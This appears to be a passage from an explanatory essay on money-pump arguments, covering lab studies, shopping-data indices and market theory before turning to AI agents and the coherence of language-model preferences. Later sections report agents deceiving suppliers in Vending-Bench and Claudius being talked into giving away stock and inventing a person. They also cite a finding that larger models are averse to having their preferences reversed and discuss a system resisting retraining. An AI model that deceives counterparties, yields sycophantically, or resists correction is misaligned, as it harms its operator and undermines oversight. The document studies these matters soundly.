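Loomes and colleagues describe two later studies that extended this result. In 2003, Todd Cherry, Thomas Crocker and Jason Shogren found that people who had lost money on bets also became more consistent in imaginary choices, where the prizes were experiences such as seeing a grizzly bear and no trader could exploit them. In 2007, Cherry and Shogren found that hypothetical examples of a money pump had the same effect as actually losing money.

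In the 2003 study, people became consistent mainly by lowering their price for the long shot. They could have avoided the money pump equally well by raising their price for the safer bet or by choosing the long shot. In the 2007 study, people who had learned about the money pump later put lower prices on other long shots too, even when they priced each one on its own.

Loomes and colleagues doubt that daily life teaches people to have consistent preferences. They argue that overt money pumps outside the laboratory are mostly confidence tricks, which people avoid by following simple rules, such as ignoring unsolicited offers. Someone who never answers the door to salesmen can avoid being exploited in this way even if their preferences are inconsistent.

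### Markets where nobody runs a pump

Even if people rarely meet a money pump, ordinary buying and selling might make them consistent. In 1996, James Cox and David Grether had groups of five people sell each bet in five consecutive auctions. Whoever asked the lowest price sold the bet at the second-lowest price, and the others had to play theirs. Among people who chose the safer bet, the share who priced the long shot higher fell from 75% in the first auction to 28% in the fifth. But among people who chose the long shot, the share who priced the safer bet higher rose from 8% to 33%. Many inconsistencies remained, though they were no longer mostly in one direction.

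Loomes and colleagues suspect that the sellers were partly copying the market. The second-lowest price is lower than most sellers' own asking prices, so sellers who move towards it ask for less. Prices for long shots vary more than prices for safer bets, so they fall further. The common reversal then becomes rarer even if nobody has learned what the bets are worth to them.

To avoid this, Loomes and colleagues set the market price at the middle of the prices people named. They had 175 students buy and sell the two bets described above, with six rounds of each auction, and then choose between the bets.

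| | Chose safer bet, priced long shot higher | Chose long shot, priced safer bet higher |
|---|---|---|
| Selling, round 1 | 49 | 10 |
| Selling, round 6 | 42 | 19 |
| Buying, round 1 | 39 | 10 |
| Buying, round 6 | 41 | 12 |

The total number of reversals rose slightly in both markets, so after six rounds about a third of the students were still inconsistent.

One reason people learn faster from a money pump than from an auction may be that only some mistakes in an auction cost them money. Suppose a bet is worth £3 to someone, but they ask for £5. If the market price is £4, they fail to sell and miss a gain of £1. If it is £2.50, they would not have wanted to sell anyway, so the mistake costs them nothing and they have no reason to correct it. In a money pump, they lose money on every reversal.

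Many of these people may have had stable preferences all along but reported them badly. Berg, Dickhaut and Rietz, in *Preference Reversals*, reanalysed earlier experiments and found that when payments gave people good reason to answer truthfully, a model of fixed preferences plus random errors fitted the data as well as any model could. If so, a money pump that works on such people makes money from their errors.

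### What a trader could earn from shopping records

Economists have also estimated how much money a trader could extract from people's ordinary purchases. The money pump index of Echenique and colleagues expresses this amount as a share of what the shopper spent. *Tractable Estimation of the Money Pump Index* (Kader, 2026) gives an example with three purchases of three goods, which we can call rice, milk and coffee. The first two are enough to show how the index works. Rice, milk and coffee cost $2, $1 and $4 in the first month, and $2, $3 and $1 in the second.

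| Basket | Cost in first month | Cost in second month |
|---|---|---|
| Bought in first month: 1 rice, 1 milk, 2 coffee | $11 | $7 |
| Bought in second month: 1 rice, 2 milk, 1 coffee | $8 | $9 |

The shopper paid $11 and $9, or $20. Buying the same baskets in the opposite order would have cost $8 and $7, or $15. A trader who bought them in that order and sold them to the shopper at the prices the shopper paid would make $5, so the index is 5/20, or 25%.

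The shopper pays this trader exactly what the shop would have charged, so the trader leaves them no poorer. The dean's candidate, by contrast, would have kept $60 without the trades. The index therefore measures money the shopper could have saved.

When there are more than two purchases, Echenique and colleagues take the average or the median over all the inconsistent circles. For their 494 households, both came to about 6%, or $12.80 of an average monthly food bill of $213. The median household had only two inconsistent pairs of months out of a possible 325. A trader would have made around $50 from such a household in two years, about 1% of what it spent on food, rather than $12.80 every month.

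Echenique and colleagues knew the shelf prices but not every coupon a household could have used, so their estimate of what households lost may be too high. They calculated that the resulting price errors could account for all the inconsistencies they found. Their test requires strong evidence to classify a household as irrational, but the result held until they reduced the assumed errors to a fifth of the size the coupons suggested.

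### How economists now understand and compute the index

Two years of shopping, grouped into 26 four-week periods, contain about 4 × 10²⁵ possible circles of purchases. Echenique and colleagues checked only those with up to four purchases. Kader estimates the average over circles of every length by putting the purchases in a random order, drawing a small set of circles from that order (625 for 26 purchases), and repeating this with other orders. Some lengths come up more often than others, so Kader weights them to compensate. For the same households, this method takes seconds and gives results close to those of Echenique and colleagues, so leaving out the longer circles made little difference.

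Lanier and colleagues use a different measure, the most a trader could make by rearranging all of a shopper's purchases. They prove that if the shopper's tastes stay the same and satisfaction adds up across periods, this total equals the least the shopper could have overspent to reach the same overall satisfaction, whatever those tastes are.

This measure is stricter than the 2011 index. Suppose someone buys one bag of coffee at $1, gets a pay rise, and then buys two bags at $2 each. They spend $5 in total, but would have spent $4 if they had bought two bags first and one later. The total money pump is therefore $1. The 2011 index is zero, because they spent only $1 in the first period, when two bags would have cost $2. Few people would call this shopper irrational, since they didn't have the money for a second bag until after the pay rise.

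Lanier and colleagues also find that a trader who knows only how often each price and each basket occurs would eventually earn as much per period as one who could foresee every purchase. This result requires the pattern of prices and purchases to stay the same indefinitely, so it would not hold if the shopper's habits changed.

### When a change of taste looks like a mistake

Both measures treat purchases made on different dates as if they came from one fixed ranking, so they can count a change of taste as a mistake. The shopper in the two-purchase example may have bought more coffee in the first month because they had guests.

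Echenique and colleagues show that someone who switches between two sets of tastes can have a positive money pump index even when prices barely change, and that the index grows as the two sets differ more. Since most of the values they found were small, they infer that tastes were stable. They also compared seasons, dividing food into ice cream and everything else. The average index was 1.5% between summer and winter and 2.2% between winter and spring, the opposite of what seasonal tastes should produce.

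But the index can also be low when tastes have changed. Echenique and colleagues note that shops often cut prices when demand is highest. If ice cream is cheaper in July and people also want more of it then, their purchases look like a sensible response to the price. A change in tastes can therefore make people look inconsistent, or go undetected if it happens to coincide with a matching change in prices.

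### Competition and what buyers understand

The dean can charge $20 a swap because he is the only person offering contracts. If a second dean could offer the same swaps, he would charge $19, and the first would then drop his fee to $18. If swaps cost nothing to arrange, they would keep undercutting each other until the fee was almost zero. The candidate could still trade through the whole cycle of contracts, but would pay practically nothing to do so.

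In *Safety in Markets*, Laibson and Yariv (2007) prove the general result that in a competitive market, no one makes a series of trades that leaves them strictly worse off. This holds whatever consumers believe about how they will behave in future, and even if their preferences change over time, as the shirt wearer's did between Thursday and Saturday. A monopolist could exploit some of these consumers, but competition removes the profit from doing so.

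The protection weakens when trading costs money. If each change of contract takes $5 of paperwork, even an honest dean has to charge $5, and the candidate loses $15 per circle although nobody profits. In an earlier version of *Safety in Markets*, Yariv and Laibson (2004) conclude that with such costs, a losing series of trades is plausible only if people misjudge their own future behaviour. Someone who foresaw reversing a trade soon would refuse to pay for it, much as the candidate with foresight stops before completing the circle.

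Competition helps people less when they misunderstand what they are buying. Rubinstein and Spiegler (2008), in *Money Pumps in the Market*, study people who decide whether to buy a lottery by asking one previous buyer how it went. Suppose a $10 ticket pays $10.50 nine times out of ten and nothing otherwise. Nine out of ten previous buyers will recommend it, but buyers lose 55 cents on average. Rubinstein and Spiegler show that a market can exploit such people through speculative trade in an asset with no value of its own.

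A seller in this market can keep making money even if each victim learns as quickly as Chu and Chu's subjects did, because newcomers who have heard only good reports can replace buyers who leave after a bad experience. This can happen without any buyer having a circular ranking or being fooled twice.

### Everyday candidates

The person who started the forum discussion *Real-world examples of money-pumping?* had spent months looking for a clear case and found none. Overdraft fees and addictions came close, but they looked like swindles or personal failings, whereas a money pump should feel to its victim like a series of welcome trades. Other participants suggested further cases:

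- An acquaintance bought games consoles, found he couldn't pay his rent, sold them at a loss, and did the same again a few months later.
- Habitual gamblers keep placing bets that lose money on average.
- Users of penny auctions pay for each bid, and most lose money.
- Some people take out expensive loans against their next salary every month for years.

The example of the consoles comes closest to a circular series of trades, because the buyer ends up without a console again and with less money. But he bought when he had forgotten about the rent and sold when it was due. A participant in the discussion attributed this to bad budgeting, which is possible even for someone with a perfectly consistent preference ranking.

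Gamblers may be paying for the game itself. One participant's mother takes $40 to the slot machines, enjoys playing, and comes home with more than she took about one time in four. Her losses no more show that she is the victim of a money pump than buying a cinema ticket would. This explanation is less convincing for gamblers who want to stop and can't. Another participant's comment suggests a useful test, which is whether gamblers would take the same excitement for less money, as they should if excitement is what they are paying for.

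The victims of penny auctions seem to leave gradually, as they work out what is happening. One participant guessed that people can be money-pumped only a few times before they notice and change, which fits the laboratory results.

An unused subscription drains money more slowly, and may last longer. Someone who pays $10 a month for a gym they never visit loses $120 a year, but they don't swap anything or return to an earlier position through a series of choices. They may not be choosing at all, because the payments continue unless they cancel, whereas the candidate has to accept each of the dean's offers. If the member would cancel as soon as they saw the bill, their preferences are consistent and the problem is inattention. If they keep paying because they expect to start going next month, the problem is that they predict their own behavior badly.

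People can take out monthly salary loans for decades. Suppose someone pays a $45 fee every month to borrow $300 two weeks before their salary arrives. The fees come to $540 a year, and the borrower could stop paying them permanently by saving $300 once. Participants disagreed about why people don't do this. One suggested that borrowers respond to whichever bill is most urgent and don't add up the fees. But having $300 two weeks early could also be worth more than $45 to someone every month. That person would keep paying for as long as they earned a salary, even though their preferences were fixed and not cyclic.

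## Whether machines can repeat a decision without change

Someone who takes out a salary loan every month remembers last month's fee and may eventually tire of paying it. A language model may have no memory of earlier conversations. Its answers depend on the text it receives and on its weights, the numbers set during training. If the operator (the person or company running the model) keeps the weights fixed and starts every conversation with the same instructions, the millionth customer deals with the same model as the first.

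The money pump's victim, who keeps answering the same offers without changing, is therefore more like this software than like any person. The description fits other AI systems less well, because some agents keep notes on what they have done and some operators retrain or correct their models.

### The same offer a million times

Suppose a model negotiates for its operator and ranks three contracts in a circle, as the dean's candidate does. If a trader leads it round the circle once, at a cent a trade, the operator loses three cents, which nobody would notice. If traders do the same in a million conversations, the operator loses $30,000, though no copy of the model makes more than three trades. An operator can run thousands of copies at once, whereas a person who spent a minute on each circle would need almost two years without a break to lose as much.

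When the third offer arrives within a conversation, the first two trades are part of the text the model is processing, so it can look back at them as Schick suggested. A trader can prevent this by making each trade in a new conversation, as long as a database records which contract the operator now holds. The trader then needs three million conversations to make the same $30,000.

The trader can also learn while the model does not. A person who has turned down a suspicious offer will be on guard next time, but if a model refuses, the trader can open a new conversation, try a different wording, and keep whichever wording works.

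| Part of the assumption | Fixed weights, fresh conversations | Agent with notes or a long record | System that its operator corrects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences stay fixed | Yes, though only as probabilities | The weights do, but the record can change the answers | Only until the next update |
| The agent judges each offer alone | Between conversations, but not within one | Only if it has lost the record of earlier offers | Each copy may, but the operator can compare conversations |
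| The agent must answer every offer | Usually, though it can answer with a refusal | Often not, since it can ignore a supplier | The operator can withdraw it from service |
| The offers never end | They last as long as the service does | They stop when the task ends or the money runs out | They may continue after a correction has ended the losses |

### A decision as a probability

A language model writes by giving each possible next word a probability and drawing one at random. Unless the operator turns this randomness off, a model with unchanged weights can output an acceptance of an offer in one conversation and a refusal of the same offer in the next. The policy is still fixed, but it assigns a probability to each answer.

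Suppose the model accepts each of the three trades 90% of the time. It completes the circle in 72.9% of conversations, so the completed circles in a million conversations cost the operator about $21,870. If the conversations are independent, the standard deviation of that total is only about $13. The randomness that makes a single conversation hard to predict therefore hardly affects what a trader can expect from a million of them.

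If the randomness is turned off, the model will accept an offer with a given wording either nearly every time or hardly ever, so a trader who finds a wording that works can keep using it.

### How consistent language models' choices are

This matters only if the model's ranking is circular. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, found that the rankings of large models are mostly not circular. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property, and asked 23 models which of two events they would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They varied the order of the options and repeated the questions, so the result for each pair was a probability.

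They fitted these probabilities with a formula in which the value of each event varies randomly around an average. If event x has average value μₓ and standard deviation σₓ, and likewise for y, the probability of choosing x over y is Φ((μₓ − μᵧ)/√(σₓ² + σᵧ²)), where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below t. If the averages are 1 and 0 and both variances are 0.5, the probability of choosing x is 84%.

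The formula fitted larger models better. Larger models were also more decisive, and their choices among three events were less likely to form a cycle (preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A). The chance of a cycle fell below 1% for the largest models, compared with 25% for random answers. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted value more than 60% of the time.

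A rate below 1% is low, but a trader needs only one circle. Five hundred events make about 20.7 million sets of three, so a rate of 1% would leave about 200,000 circles. Many of these would come from near-ties, where random sampling produces a circle on one occasion and not on the next, so a trader couldn't rely on them. The models also had to choose, so a model that could not compare two events would look as if it found them almost equally good.

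Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, doubt that each model has a single ranking. They asked seven open-weight models (whose weights anyone can download) to compare pairs of jokes, people in self-driving-car dilemmas, American cities and radioactive isotopes, with 50 items in each category. The models had to choose the funnier joke, the person the car should sacrifice, the larger city and the isotope with the longer half-life. Each pair appeared repeatedly, in four wordings and both orders.

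If a model has one ranking and the same amount of random noise affects each item, it should choose at least as consistently between distant items as between neighbours. A model that picks A over B 70% of the time and B over C 80% of the time should pick A over C at least 80% of the time. Nearly every combination of model and task broke this rule by more than chance would explain. The violations remained when Chawla and colleagues compared only answers to the same wording in the same order. Violations also appeared in the questions about cities and isotopes, which asked for facts rather than preferences, so some probably reflect muddled knowledge.

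This result conflicts less with *Utility Engineering* than it may seem to, because its formula allows some events to vary more than others, in which case the rule can fail. Suppose x has an average of 2 and a standard deviation of 10, while y and z have averages of 1 and 0 and standard deviations of 0.1. The model then picks x over y 54% of the time and y over z almost always, but x over z only 58% of the time.

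The formula cannot produce circular preferences, however, because the favourite in each pair is always the item with the higher average. Chawla and colleagues found such a circle in OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B. The model chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but it strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete.

They suggest that a model switches between several rankings, each of which is transitive, much as Regenwetter and colleagues suggested for Tversky's students. For the moral dilemmas, they estimate the effective number of rankings at 1.0 for Gemma 4 31B and 4.9 for DeepSeek-R1 14B. It was about 2.6 for answers pooled from many people.

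If they are right, a trader's success depends on how long a model keeps to one ranking. A model that is equally likely to rank the dean's contracts ABC, BCA or CAB accepts each trade in the circle two-thirds of the time. If it draws one ranking for the whole conversation, it never completes the circle, because every ranking rules out one of the three trades. If it draws a new ranking for each trade, it completes the circle without a refusal about 30% of the time, and a trader who repeats refused offers needs an average of 4.5 offers per circle. Chawla and colleagues asked about one pair at a time, so their results fit either possibility.

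Circular judgements seem to be more common when models compare pieces of writing. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), a study of preferences between long answers, reports circular judgements in 4.7% of testable cases for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini 2.5.

Rewording a question can also change a model's answer. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) reports that when researchers paraphrased the questions in six standard tests, models on average gave at least two different answers to 15–30% of them. Those questions had correct answers, and models may be more or less sensitive to the wording of an offer. But any sensitivity helps a trader who can try out wordings on fresh copies of the model.

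All four studies used models older or smaller than the strongest ones of late 2026, and no study tried to take money from a model.

### Agents that keep a record

An agent that works on one task for a long time accumulates a record, which could help it avoid repeating a bad trade but could also change how it behaves. Andon Labs, a San Francisco startup that tests AI agents, studies this with *Vending-Bench 2*, in which models run a vending machine for a simulated year. Each model starts with $500, pays a $2 daily fee, and tries to finish with as much money as possible. It can take notes and set itself reminders. Some suppliers quote unreasonable prices or try to switch the goods, and unhappy customers demand refunds.

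A year takes between 3,000 and 6,000 messages. GPT-6 Astra finished with an average balance of $15,515 over five runs, and the tenth-best model with $7,343. The best models tended to use their tools at a steady rate all year. This is good evidence that they can pursue one goal through thousands of decisions. It is weaker evidence that their preferences stay the same, because the instructions state the goal, and a model's ranking of particular suppliers or products could change during the year without affecting its balance much.

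Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that by September 2026 all three models had deceived suppliers. Claude Opus 5.5 made up price histories, GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for, and Grok 4.7 had a written policy of hiding duplicate shipments. Opus 5.5 earned an average of $9,235, less than the older Opus 5, which averaged $11,182.

A language model can process only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, and an agent that runs on one loses earlier events unless it has recorded them elsewhere. Since April 2026, Mona, an agent running on Google's Gemini, has managed a Stockholm café with human baristas for Andon Labs. In May, the Associated Press (2026) reported sales of just over $5,700 and less than $5,000 left in the budget. Landymore (2026), in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*, adds that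 Mona had started with $21,000 and had ordered 3,000 rubber gloves and 6,000 napkins. Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs suggested that Mona forgets an order once it drops out of the context window.

If so, Mona can receive an offer of gloves when thousands are already in the storeroom and judge it as if it were the first. An agent can lose its own plans in the same way. Stan (2026), in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*, describes Luna, an agent that manages a shop in San Francisco and dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had forgotten a policy it had written and needed a reminder before it acted. McClennen's resolute agent keeps to a plan by self-control, which doesn't help an agent that has forgotten the plan.

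The café also gives a practical reason to doubt that offers to a machine would never end. In November, Tuutti (2026) reported in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* that the café made fewer than ten sales on most days. On many days, the cost of running the model matched or exceeded the café's takings, which gives an operator good reason to stop well before the millionth conversation.

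### A shop that kept giving discounts

Customers of another shop repeatedly asked an AI agent for discounts. In 2025, Anthropic described how its model Claude Sonnet 3.7 had run a small shop in the company's San Francisco office. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers through the office's messaging service. It kept notes because its full history would not have fitted into the context window.

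Staff talked Claudius into giving out many discount codes, and it let other customers use these to lower prices it had already quoted. It also gave some items away, from a bag of crisps to a tungsten cube. One employee questioned the 25% staff discount when 99% of customers were staff. If staff also made 99% of the purchases, the discount would have cut revenue by almost a quarter. An item that cost the shop $2.40 and normally sold for $3 would have sold for $2.25, a loss of 15 cents.

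Claudius agreed with the criticism and announced it would get rid of discount codes, but it was offering them again within days. Chu and Chu's subjects, by comparison, typically stopped contradicting themselves after one or two losses.

The shop lost money, but its discounts aren't evidence of a circular ranking. Anthropic suspects that training Claude to be helpful made it too ready to agree to requests. An agent that cares more about pleasing the customer in front of it than about a few dollars of profit could give all those discounts with fixed, transitive preferences. Claudius's change of course is harder to explain this way, because it opposed discounts when it considered the policy as a whole but granted them when it considered one customer at a time.

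Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase in which Claudius got newer models, better instructions, a record of what each item had cost, and a manager agent called Seymour Cash. After Seymour Cash arrived, the number of discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items by half. But refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and both give up the whole price of an item. Seymour Cash denied more than a hundred of Claudius's requests to treat customers leniently and approved about eight times as many.

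The shop became profitable in most weeks. Anthropic gives much of the credit to a procedure that made Claudius check prices and delivery times before quoting them. Some of the pressure on Claudius also stopped because the staff had begun to tire of asking for deals.

Anthropic then let journalists at the Wall Street Journal try the shop. PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026) reports that they talked the agent into giving away a PlayStation 5, a live fish and all its other stock. Rubinstein and Spiegler describe a market in which new victims replace those who have learned, but in this case new exploiters replaced those who had become bored.

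A later agent, Andon Labs' Vendo, resisted a different kind of pressure. About 25 editors and reporters at Fortune (2026) tried to make it misbehave, but it refused requests for firearms and marijuana and rejected a forged letter on hotel notepaper. An agent that refuses forbidden goods can still give in to requests for discounts. Claudius, for example, had turned down orders for sensitive items while it was giving away its stock.

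During long runs, these agents sometimes stopped acting as shopkeepers. On 31 March 2025, Claudius made up a conversation with an Andon Labs employee who did not exist. The next day, it announced that it would deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. It returned to normal after working out that it was April Fool's Day. In the second phase, Claudius and Seymour Cash sometimes spent the night exchanging messages about "eternal transcendence". Nobody retrained the models during these episodes. Fixed weights therefore don't guarantee steady behaviour over a long run, because the text an agent accumulates can change what it does next.

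### Correction by the operator

Claudius's lasting improvements came mostly from Anthropic and Andon Labs, which changed its models, instructions and tools. An operator has the records of every conversation, so it can see repeated losses that no single copy can. If it notices a loss of three cents per conversation after 10,000 conversations, the money pump has cost it $300. It would lose the full $30,000 only if it never checked the records.

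The operator could correct the model without changing its ranking by instructing it never to buy back a contract it has already held. This would end the pump, but the model would stop one trade too late, like the candidate who only refused to buy back contract A.

Retraining can change the ranking. Mazeika and colleagues retrained a model to match the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly, whose members they based on American census data. This reduced the model's political bias, including in situations that weren't in its training. A retrained system's preferences are therefore fixed only between updates, and the operator chooses the new ones. If the preferences form a circle, the operator also has to choose which comparison to reverse, since the loss doesn't determine which one.

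A model may itself have preferences about such changes. Mazeika and colleagues presented the models with futures in which one of their current preferences had reversed. Larger models tended to be more averse to reversals of their strongest preferences. The researchers point out that this doesn't show that today's models actively resist retraining. If a future system did resist successfully, the assumption of fixed preferences would fit that system better than any system that its operator can correct.

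### The claim that exploitation makes machines coherent

Some writers on AI expect capable systems to end up with consistent preferences whatever their operators do. In 2007, the AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued that a system would have to maximise expected utility to avoid being exploitable. Eliezer Yudkowsky, another early writer on the risks of AI, has defended a similar view. The argument uses the idea of a dominated strategy, which is worse than some available alternative in at least one way the agent cares about and better in none. Paying the dean $60 to get back contract A is an example.

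1. An agent will be liable to choose dominated strategies unless we can represent it as maximising expected utility.
2. Sufficiently capable AI systems will not choose dominated strategies.
3. So we will be able to represent sufficiently capable AI systems as maximising expected utility.

Supporters have often said that "coherence theorems" prove the first step. The philosopher Elliott Thornley replied in 2023 that there are no such theorems. He went through the results that people cite:

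- Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem states that we can represent an agent as maximising expected utility if and only if its preferences satisfy four axioms: completeness, transitivity, independence and continuity. It does not mention dominated strategies. A similar theorem by Leonard Savage, which also derives the agent's probabilities from its preferences, does not mention them either.
- The Dutch book theorems do concern sure losses, but they restrict an agent's beliefs and not its preferences.
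- The complete class theorem does connect avoiding dominated policies with maximising expected utility, but it assumes from the start that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive.

Money-pump arguments come closer to what the first step needs, but they are not theorems because they rely on debatable assumptions such as separability. Thornley also points out that Omohundro overlooked completeness and that Gustafsson's money pumps for the other three axioms assume it.

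Thornley is right about what the theorems state. A supporter can still use money-pump arguments to defend the first step, but must then show that the assumptions of those arguments hold for machines. Completeness is the hardest axiom to defend this way, because an agent that cannot compare two options has a simple way to avoid losing money.

### A rule for options the agent cannot compare

Suppose someone with contract A cannot say whether it is better or worse than a job at a museum. This differs from liking the two equally, because an extra dollar of salary wouldn't make them prefer the professorship. A trader announces two offers:

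1. Give up contract A and take the museum job.
2. Give up the museum job and get contract A back, for $20.

The person has no preference against either trade. If they accept both, they pay $20 for the contract they started with. But their preferences don't make them accept, whereas the dean's candidate prefers to accept each offer.

Thornley's rule is that an agent that has turned down an option should never choose anything it likes less than that option. Under this rule, someone who gave up A for the museum job will refuse to buy A back for $20, because they like that less than the free A they gave up. They keep the museum job, which they do not consider worse than A.

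The rule never makes an agent act against its preferences, as long as its preferences are transitive, it knows the offers in advance and it can use backward induction. Thornley proves this by contradiction:

1. Suppose the agent turned down A and now has to choose between B and C. It likes B less than A, so the rule rules out B.
2. Suppose also that it prefers B to C, so that choosing C would go against its preferences.
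3. Then, by transitivity, it also likes C less than A, so everything it could reach by giving up A was worse than A.
4. An agent that looks ahead would have seen this and kept A, which contradicts the first step.

Under this rule, the agent's choice depends on an option it no longer has, so the rule violates separability. Gustafsson's strongest objection to resolute choice is that a resolute agent acts against what it now prefers. The rule avoids this objection because it applies only where the agent has no preference. Gustafsson could still ask why a free A should matter once it is no longer available. Thornley can answer that the agent has to settle the choice somehow and loses nothing by settling it this way.

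The rule helps much less when an agent has cyclic preferences. To follow it, the dean's candidate would have to stop at C despite preferring B to C.

Following the rule also requires memory. A model that starts every conversation afresh has no record of what earlier copies turned down. Suppose it chooses at random when it cannot compare two options, and a trader makes each offer in a new conversation and repeats it until the model accepts. The operator will lose $20 after an average of four offers. An agent with good records can follow the rule easily, and an operator could protect a model without memory by giving each copy a list of the options that earlier copies turned down.

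Tan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, agree with Thornley that a rational agent need not maximise expected utility. They suggest building AI tools whose preferences are consistent only within their own task. A chess program works roughly this way, since it can be very hard to beat without ranking anything outside the game.

Maximising expected utility does not by itself imply that a system will seek resources or resist being switched off, though supporters of the exploitation argument often suggest that it does. A utility function can depend on an agent's own actions as well as on what it ends up with, so a trading system could assign the highest utility to making a profit through legal trades and stopping when its operator tells it to.

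### Where the losses would have to come from

Even if a clever enough trader could take money from any incoherent agent, this would change AI systems only if they actually lost money and the losses changed their preferences. Training probably provides few such losses. A language model first learns to predict text, and nobody trades with it during that stage. Later, people or programs score its answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

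Scoring answers during training may favour a consistent ranking. If three answers score 3, 2 and 1, the scores cannot form a circle, so training rewards a transitive ranking without anyone exploiting the model. Mazeika and colleagues found coherent choices without pumping the models, and scoring might help to explain why they found fewer circles in larger ones.

A developer could deliberately expose agents to these losses by training them in simulated markets with dishonest traders. Overcharging an agent teaches it about prices, but only losses from being led through a circle of trades would push it to change a circular ranking. Training could cover only a small fraction of the millions of possible circles, so the agent would have to apply the lesson to the rest. People in Cherry and Shogren's experiments did carry the lesson over, but an agent might instead learn, as people do, just to ignore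 unsolicited offers.

Many losses occur in deployment, but they don't change the model's weights by themselves. The copy that lost three cents stops when its conversation ends. The operator has to notice the loss and decide what to do, and the cheapest remedy may be a new instruction or a spending limit. Anthropic's attempt to stop the discounts also shows that trying to reduce one kind of loss can increase another.

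Operators might instead keep the systems that lose least and drop the others. Over time, this could favour coherent systems, but it could also favour overly cautious ones. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, three leading models each started five real businesses. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that each business started with $1,000 and that none had made a profit after 77 hours.

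| Model | Average loss per business | Total sales |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $89 | 0 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $203 | 11 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | $256 | 1 |

Just over three days is too short to judge a business, but the model that sold nothing had the smallest loss, so an operator who chose by losses alone would have picked it.

Greater capability may also weaken the pressure to become coherent. An agent that remembers past trades and foresees future ones can avoid most money pumps without changing its preferences, and the few losses it suffers may be tiny compared with what it earns. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz's upfront pump would still work on a far-sighted agent with circular preferences, but a trader would first have to discover those preferences.
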